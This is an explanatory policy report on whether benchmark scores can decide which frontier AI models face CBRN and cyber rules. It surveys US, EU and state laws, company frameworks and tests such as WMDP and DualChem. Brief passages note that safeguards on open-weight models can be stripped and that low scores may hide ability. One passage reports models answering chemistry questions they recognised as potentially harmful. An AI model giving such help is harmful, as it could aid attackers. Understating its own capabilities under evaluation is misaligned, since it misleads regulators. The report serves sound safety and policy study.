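# Why benchmark scores may not be enough to regulate frontier AI models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats

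## What does it mean to regulate an AI model by its benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Some are exams with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Others give a model a practical job, such as fixing a software fault, and check whether the fix works. Governments are interested in the scores because they want to know which models are dangerous enough to need special rules, and a test score looks like an objective way to decide. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models.

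The threats of concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and cyberattacks. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In a cyberattack, a model can do some of the attacker's work as well as give advice.

Regulators who want to reduce these risks can choose from a fairly standard list of duties. They might require a developer to test a model before release, protect its files from theft, notify the government or report incidents. These duties take money and staff time, and most AI models have no bearing on weapons. Applying every duty to every model would overwhelm both small developers and the regulator with paperwork, so regulators need a way to decide which models the duties should cover.

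A law that attaches duties to AI models needs a way to tell them apart, and the usual way is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. The measure can describe the developer (number of employees), the resources used to build the model (often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its training), the model itself (its score on a test) or its impact (number of users). Some people would rather regulate uses than models, and Ball (2025) treats this choice as a key debate in the field.

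Regulating by test scores has some advantages. The California report advises policymakers to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule, so a rule against misuse of dangerous capabilities should look at evaluations of those capabilities. Outsiders can repeat a test, whereas checking a developer's claim about training compute may mean monitoring its computers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot serve every purpose. One drawback is that a score exists only once there is a model to test, so it cannot trigger duties about how the developer trains that model.

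The California report cites the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, as a precedent for testing the product itself. Laboratories check products against this limit. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how benchmarks differ, because a lead test measures the substance that poisons the child, while it takes several inferences to connect a benchmark score to any harm.

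### Which models, and which tests?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but there is no agreed cutoff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a definition without fixed numbers, which changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions a model receives.

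Under relative definitions like these, a model can leave the frontier because better ones have appeared, even though its ability to help a weapon-maker has not changed. A specialized system may never enter the frontier at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some systems could have dangerous capabilities in one area and still do poorly on general benchmarks. Finding the most dangerous models may therefore require different tests from finding the most advanced ones.

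A benchmark is one kind of capability evaluation, which is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do. Other kinds include expert probing of the model and trials with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes automated benchmarks as relatively quick to run but often limited in insight, while expert probing and human trials take longer and give better evidence about real risk. Human trials usually measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 25 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A benchmark cannot measure uplift because it has no human participants or comparison group.

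### From a score to a legal duty

Between a list of test questions and a legal obligation there are five steps, and each asks the regulator to take something on trust.

| Step | What happens | What the regulator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Experts write or select questions and exercises | The tasks represent the threat |
| Running the model | Testers put the tasks to the model under set conditions | The run shows the model's best |
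| Computing a score | A scoring rule turns the answers into a number | The score tracks potential harm |
| Applying a threshold | The regulator compares the number with a cut-off | Harm becomes unacceptable at about that value |
| Imposing a duty | The developer must test further, add security or notify | The model that testers ran is the model that people use |

Companies' own safety policies work in much the same way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes policies that commit developers to protect a model from theft and limit its misuse as it approaches a capability threshold. The policies also commit them to halt development or deployment if those measures fall short.

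The choice of tasks can determine a benchmark's result. Cyber assessments typically use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Amazon's assessment of its own model, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), reports better scores on theoretical cybersecurity knowledge but no change in the risk of practical attacks as measured by capture-the-flag exercises. A regulator using only one of these tests would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether the model had become more dangerous, depending on which test it chose. Specialists describe this as a problem of content validity, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains as whether the tasks cover the relevant domain.

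A benchmark score also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that most of the models it tested exceeded its thresholds for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, but acknowledged that its low-effort conditions might not reflect what motivated attackers would do. This limitation matters less for high scorers, because a model that scores high on a sound test with little help is unlikely to become less capable with more. When a model scores low, the regulator doesn't know whether it lacks the ability or the testers stopped too early.

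Even if well-chosen tasks are run perfectly, the regulator still has to link the score to harm, which is probably the hardest step. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for bias and toxic language as well as misuse. They found that 79% relied mainly or solely on the share of pass or fail outcomes, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity. A pass-or-fail test without severity levels counts a trivial lapse the same as a catastrophic one. They also point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a similar problem in legal definitions, where training compute is used as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. A benchmark score is a closer proxy for capability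 than compute is, but it is still a proxy.

The law could limit risk itself instead of a proxy for it, as rules in other industries do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They judge estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for this approach. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. This is a sensible compromise, but the thresholds still depend on a value judgement that no test can settle, about how much added risk of a biological attack a society should accept in return for a useful model.

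The final assumption, that the tested model is the one in use, may not hold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version identical or very similar to the one developers will release, because techniques for inferring a finished model's abilities from an earlier version are not yet reliable. It also notes that a model will perform differently with internet access and other tools than without them. Those tools can change in a week, but a legal classification usually has to last for months or years.

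### One number, three questions

People often use a single benchmark score to judge what a model can do, what it will do for a user who asks, and how much harm would follow if it did.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to do something from its propensity to do it. It observes that completing a task in a test reveals little about when a system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences. Much of the gap between ability and behaviour comes from safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. For example, a model may be able to give detailed information about toxins but be trained to refuse all questions about them.

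If a model declines a test question and the scoring rule counts the refusal as a wrong answer, a model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it looks the same as one that lacks the knowledge. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, this confusion may do limited damage while the safeguards hold. It is serious for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because users can remove the refusals and the knowledge remains. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists testing a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions among its good practices. Such a test measures ability more cleanly, but because the restrictions are reduced, it doesn't show what an ordinary user of the released product would get.

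Harm also depends on who the users are, what they could have done without the model, and what obstacles they face. A would-be attacker with excellent advice may have no access to hazardous materials or a laboratory. Yu and colleagues suggest a partial correction for benchmarks of harmful requests, which is to multiply the share of requests that a model answers by how common such requests are among real users. This works reasonably well for everyday harms but much less well for CBRN weapons, where the relevant requests are rare and a single success could cause enormous harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that mapping measured capabilities to real-world harms remains difficult, partly because real tasks have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure.

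### A dangerous model missed, a harmless one burdened

A threshold can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a regulator adopts a 200-question biology test and imposes extra duties on any model that scores 60% or higher. Model A scores 58% and Model B scores 63%.

Model A's testers asked each question once and gave it no tools, and the scoring counted its 20 refusals as wrong answers. Its developer then publishes the parameters, users remove the refusals and connect the model to a search engine, and it begins to give accurate laboratory advice. Model B is a tutoring product that has more or less memorized the textbooks. It recites facts that any student could find in a library, but it can't help someone work out why an experiment failed. The rule burdens B but not A, which makes A a false negative and B a false positive.

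Moving the threshold does not help. At 55% the rule covers A, but it still covers B and adds any other model that scored between 55% and the old threshold. At 65% it no longer covers B, but it still misses A. A threshold can sort models correctly only if every dangerous model scores higher than every harmless one, and here the harmless model scores higher. Changing the number can fix only a badly placed threshold, so regulators need a different test or another kind of evidence to fix the ordering.

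The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may choose to select too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than running some extra tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes similar caution in 2025, when several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

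Caution also has drawbacks, and they grow when a voluntary practice becomes a legal duty. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models come nowhere near posing a catastrophic risk, and argues that it blurs the exceptional category the law was meant to create. She is criticizing training-compute thresholds, but the objection applies equally to a benchmark with a low cut-off. Over-inclusion also leaves a regulator with a fixed staff less time to examine dangerous models, because the staff must review many harmless ones.

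### Four reasons for doubt

Any classification system makes some mistakes, but there are four reasons to think that one based on benchmarks alone may make too many for CBRN and cyber threats.

One difficulty is that these models can do many different things. The same model can tutor a chemistry student, write software and plan an experiment. The obstacles an attacker faces with nuclear weapons have little in common with those in computer intrusion, so a set of tasks that represents one threat well may be nearly useless for assessing another.

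Developers and users also retrain models, compress them, connect them to new tools, and use large models to produce smaller ones. Maldonado notes that these smaller models keep much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Neither the original model's score nor its legal classification automatically applies to the resulting models.

Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty because attackers don't have to keep to the conditions of the test. They can try repeatedly, look for ways around the safeguards, and use more than one model. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but weak on implementation, and another with the opposite strengths. Each might fail an assessment that the two would pass together.

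Finally, the number of systems to test is growing. Maldonado cites a projection by the research organization Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. The most realistic evaluations, which simulate large parts of an attack and often involve human participants, are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. Cheap automated benchmarks are therefore likely to make up a larger share of testing as the number of models grows.

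## Which laws and policies use benchmarks to decide which models they cover?

Few laws use benchmark scores to decide which AI models they cover. The clearest attempt is a US executive order on cyber capability, but companies take part in its scheme voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act is binding and lists benchmarks among its criteria, but it relies mainly on training compute. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use compute and company revenue. Some developers rely more on scores in their own safety policies, although people usually weigh the scores before making a decision.

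### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order deals mostly with defending computer systems against attack. Section 3, on AI models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

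The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. Read strictly, this lets the director set the threshold but not decide whether each model exceeds it. In practice the difference may be small, because an official who sets the threshold on a secret test largely decides which models exceed it.

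Section 3 also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose which partners get this early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes these partners to be organizations such as critical infrastructure companies. The public launch could come later, although news reports usually describe the government's access as a review in the 30 days before release.

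The order uses a benchmark and a threshold to decide which models are covered, but covered status creates no legal duty to do any of this. Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Section 2 also uses the designation for defense. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A high score can therefore mark a model as both a possible threat and a tool defenders should have.

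The benchmarking process covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, however well it did on biology tests. The Congressional Research Service says the process could also leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short for the risks to be found. It also notes that the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do the technical work of building the benchmarks, or with what resources.

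### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order makes the benchmarking process classified but not the framework, and that outside observers had expected to see the details.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended meetings. According to an August Axios *Scoop* (2026), it covers a model if the model is closed, performs at the state of the art and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it. Semafor's *View* relays a similar account from Politico, in which the vetting covers only US developers' top-tier products.

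These criteria may be compatible with a secret score, since officials could use the classified threshold to define "state-of-the-art" precisely. But the exclusion of open models cannot come from any cyber test, because two models with identical scores would be treated differently if one developer kept its model on its own servers and the other published the parameters. So even in the policy that relies most on benchmarks, the score seems to be only part of the definition.

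Companies knew little more a month later. In September, an Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had shown the final text at a meeting in early August but had not let anyone scan or photograph it. Sources said the definition of a covered model was still an open question. One of them summed up the government's approach as "you know what I mean", assuming that developers know when they are making a frontier model. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

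OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot check whether a benchmark score affected how the government treated Astra. The wider dispute over secret tests is about whether anyone should trust such a score.

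The government had restricted some models before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical think tank analysis, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. De Mooy notes that the process had no published criteria throughout this period.

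The Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme amounts to licensing and is "voluntary" in name only. The order's ban on licensing does not really rebut this, because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and the Commerce Department used export controls instead. The think tank believes OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible but is an inference about motive. Officials made these decisions case by case, and nothing they published ties the decisions to a benchmark score.

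Policy since September has moved further away from benchmarks. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, with monitoring of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord is therefore broader than the order, which focuses on cyber. It applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no test to decide which models it covers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and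 to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

New criteria could still come from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced in October. It has 120 days to report on several subjects, including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department, is the civilian body with the most obvious role in writing such standards, but it is in a weak position. The June order does not mention it, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research.

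### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools and methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also enters if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

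Despite that wording, the Act does not name a benchmark or set a passing score. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Compute therefore mostly determines how models are classified, because it is the only measure of capability with a numerical threshold in Article 51. The threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026, when Rijo (2026) compared it with those in US state laws in *Explaining frontier model*.

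A developer whose model meets the compute condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. Poor benchmark results could presumably support that argument, which the Commission can reject.

Benchmarks have a clearer role below the compute line. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and it performs as well as much larger ones. The presumption does not apply, but the Commission can still designate the model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

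- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- its reach, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end-users

The benchmark criterion covers general ability and nothing specific to weapons or hacking. Under it, the Commission considers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. A model could meet the criterion through broad competence at office work, while a specialized biological model might do badly on it. The mention of biological sequences gives the Commission some room to consider such a model, but only if it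 counts as general-purpose.

Article 51 of the Act also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission could probably use this power to give a particular test much more weight than benchmarks have now.

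Once a model is in the category, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including CBRN weapons and cyber offence. For both, the concern is that a model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they can do. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations, and the code lists benchmarks as one option alongside methods such as adversarial testing, simulations and human uplift studies.

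The code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, but each company writes its own, and there is no common score. Benchmarks come closest to being decisive when a developer claims that a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and must have no reason to expect new risk scenarios or other differences that would materially increase the risk. If the claim holds, the developer can skip some of the outside evaluation the code otherwise requires. This gives developers an incentive to get low scores, which is a reason to look closely at how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

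### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses training compute, not benchmarks, to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. All developers of such models have some duties, such as publishing a transparency report. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million.

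If a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's compute presumption covers the model but SB 53 does not, regardless of the model's score on a virology test. Whether or not compute and revenue are good thresholds, they can apply before training is finished, unlike a test score.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 used compute and the cost of that compute to define its scope. The amended law follows California's SB 53 more closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also defines its scope mainly by compute and revenue. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by the California law.

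These laws first determine which models they cover, then address CBRN and cyber threats. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, but the state lets them choose the tests and cut-offs.

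The company must then comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not. A benchmark score can therefore gain legal force in California through a company's framework, even though legislators didn't choose the score. For example, a large developer that promised extra safeguards for any model above a certain score could be breaking the law if it didn't apply them.

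Congress is considering a federal law that may override some of these state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less stringent state AI laws.

### Developers' own frameworks

Companies can set a numerical threshold more easily than legislators can, because they know their own models and can change the number when it stops being useful. Magic, a US start-up that builds AI for programming, set one in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. It committed to putting a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations in place if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems. The policy covered threats including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

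A coding test measures almost nothing about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Magic used one as a quick first check, on the theory that a model that was weak at programming was unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. A false alarm would mean some extra testing for the company. This use of a benchmark is much more modest than treating the score as proof of danger, and easier to defend, although it would still miss a model that was weak at programming but dangerous in another way.

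xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 also contains a number, but it measures something different. The company set a condition for deployment that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This tests the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

OpenAI relies on overall judgement. Its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in words. For instance, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicator" scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. If a model exceeds an indicator, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results together with other evidence, such as expert probing, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

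Unlike a fixed trigger, this process can account for a misleading score. But it gives outsiders less to check, because two reasonable groups could disagree about the same results. The company also has a commercial interest in the decision, which can have large consequences. Axios reported in September that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. The framework also covers the domains unevenly. It tracks biological and chemical threats together and cyber threats separately, but the 2025 version left nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research, without the same formal levels.

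### How much depends on benchmarks alone?

No binding law described here classifies a model on its benchmark score alone. The one US policy that bases a legal label on such a score is voluntary, covers only cyber, and seems to use other criteria as well. An argument against regulating by benchmarks is therefore partly an argument against proposals and possible future policy.

Benchmarks could still gain a larger role in deciding which models are covered. The EU can give them more weight without rewriting the AI Act. De Mooy suggests that the US government publish a regularly updated compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review, while keeping its detailed tests classified. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the state should update its definition of a frontier model. Benchmark scores already influence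 decisions inside companies, and some of those decisions have legal consequences under SB 53.

| Instrument | What classifies the model | Domains | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmarks, with a threshold that the NSA director sets; the framework reportedly covers only closed, state-of-the-art models | Cyber | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate other models using several criteria, including benchmarks | Systemic risks generally | Binding |
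| EU Code of Practice | Applies to models that the Act classifies; companies define their own risk tiers | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, including CBRN and cyber | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Binding from January 2027 |
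| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly compute and revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Binding |
| Magic's policy (2024) | More than 50% on a coding benchmark triggers further tests | Cyber and biological weapons, among others | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Judgement of staff and leadership, informed by test scores | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks |

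## Can one set of tests cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats?

Policymakers usually treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, and many add cyberattacks. Because all five can cause great harm, the grouping is useful for deciding which risks deserve attention, but it is less useful for testing, since the obstacles attackers face and the things testers can check differ in each domain. Public benchmarks now cover biology, chemistry and hacking in some depth but hardly cover radiological and nuclear threats. A single score for all five would mostly reflect the domains that are easiest to test.

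### What attackers need in each domain

Cyberattacks need no controlled materials, and the main obstacle is usually skill or access to the target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) says that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it is often the hardest stage and can take years. Once someone has packaged that code in a tool, people with far less skill can use it. Most techniques are public, although a newly found flaw may stay secret for a while. Testing is comparatively easy, because an attack on a practice system either works or fails, often within minutes.

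Biology depends much more on laboratory skill. A lot of the relevant science is in ordinary journals, but a novice who has read it may still fail in the laboratory, and an experiment can take days or weeks to show whether it worked. A successful attacker may not need to produce much of a pathogen, because some pathogens spread by themselves. With chemical weapons, by contrast, the amount someone makes and releases usually limits the harm, according to a discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Li and colleagues add that a chemical attacker has to buy ingredients without alerting suppliers or the police, and usually has to work without a regulated laboratory, which makes many procedures much harder.

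The main obstacle to building a radiological weapon is getting strong radioactive material, which governments license and track. Much of the science is public because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which hardly anyone outside a government can make, and governments classify the designs. An attacker without state backing would more plausibly try to steal or smuggle the material than make it, and a test of physics knowledge does not measure the ability to do either.

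Testers can't check a model's advice on CBRN weapons the way they check its hacking, because nobody may build a weapon to see whether the advice was right. They have to use questions about related science, harmless laboratory work, or experts' opinions of a written plan. A score of 70% on a chemistry exam therefore has no natural equivalent in a test of network intrusion.

### The public tests in biology and chemistry

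The best-known attempt to cover several domains at once is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with none on radiological or nuclear threats. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists 1,273 biology questions but only 408 chemistry questions.

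Li and colleagues deliberately left the most dangerous knowledge out of their benchmark. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls. The remaining questions test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind or is closely related to it. In biology, they could test whether these questions are a good substitute, because they had withheld 122 others that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after Li and colleagues removed much of the models' hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, but only for biology and only in two fairly small models.

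Developers still use WMDP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, relies on WMDP's chemistry questions to assess knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. The models it compares scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The report acknowledges that the questions don't directly test the ability to develop or use a weapon.

LAB-Bench, also from 2024, tests practical research skills in biology, such as reading figures, finding papers and spotting errors in laboratory protocols. It used multiple-choice questions, and the best models now score so high on several parts that those parts barely distinguish between them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with 1,912 tasks, many of which require the model to write its own answer or to find the right paper or database entry first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original,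 depending on the model. The new version still does not test hands-on laboratory work or projects that take days or weeks. It also measures general research skills, so a regulator would have to infer what a high score means for weapons.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the threat because it measures whether a model can troubleshoot difficult virology experiments. The published test has 322 questions, and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Questions this hard for specialists probably require more than textbook knowledge. But the test covers only one branch of biology and involves no physical work.

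Chemistry has had fewer tests. *ChemSafetyBench* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested the accuracy and safety of models' answers on subjects such as chemical properties. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, on topics including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in advance. The roughly 30 models it tested got about half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%.

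Scale also found that models often recognized a question's potentially harmful use and answered it anyway, and that their willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. DualChem therefore gives information about both knowledge and judgement. Combining them into one score would make a knowledgeable, careful model hard to distinguish from an ignorant, careless one.

Even in biology, which has the most tests, many questions are no longer very informative for regulators. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. A regulator who reads only the total score could miss this progress, because the total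 also includes easy questions, where scores have risen less.

### Why radiological and nuclear tests are scarce

A test suite labelled "CBRN" may contain no radiological or nuclear tests. Amazon's automated CBRN suite for Nova 2.0 Lite consisted of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, a 108-question protocol test from LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* mentions radiochemical separations among WMDP's topics, but a few questions on that subject would not be enough to test for radiological weapons risk.

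Other broad assessments also leave out radiological and nuclear misuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the commercial AI security company Gray Swan, had reports on 78 models in December 2026. Its catastrophic risk areas include chemical and biological misuse but not radiological or nuclear misuse. Neither is among the seven risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

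Two new benchmarks have "nuclear" in their titles, but neither measures whether a model could help someone smuggle nuclear material. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests knowledge of nuclear engineering with factual, numerical and conceptual questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios to study models' choices on subjects such as escalation and arms control.

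Secrecy explains much of the shortage. A test needs an answer key, but governments classify many of the right answers about nuclear weapon design, so only researchers with clearance can write the key, and they can't publish it. Even a set of unclassified questions could show an attacker what to look for. Radiological threats involve fewer secrets, so the shortage there may have more to do with priorities. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, left nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research.

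Governments can test models in secret instead. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on classified tests of its models' nuclear and radiological knowledge. Outsiders don't know the detailed results. These tests also don't determine which models Executive Order 14409 covers, because the order's classified process concerns only cyber.

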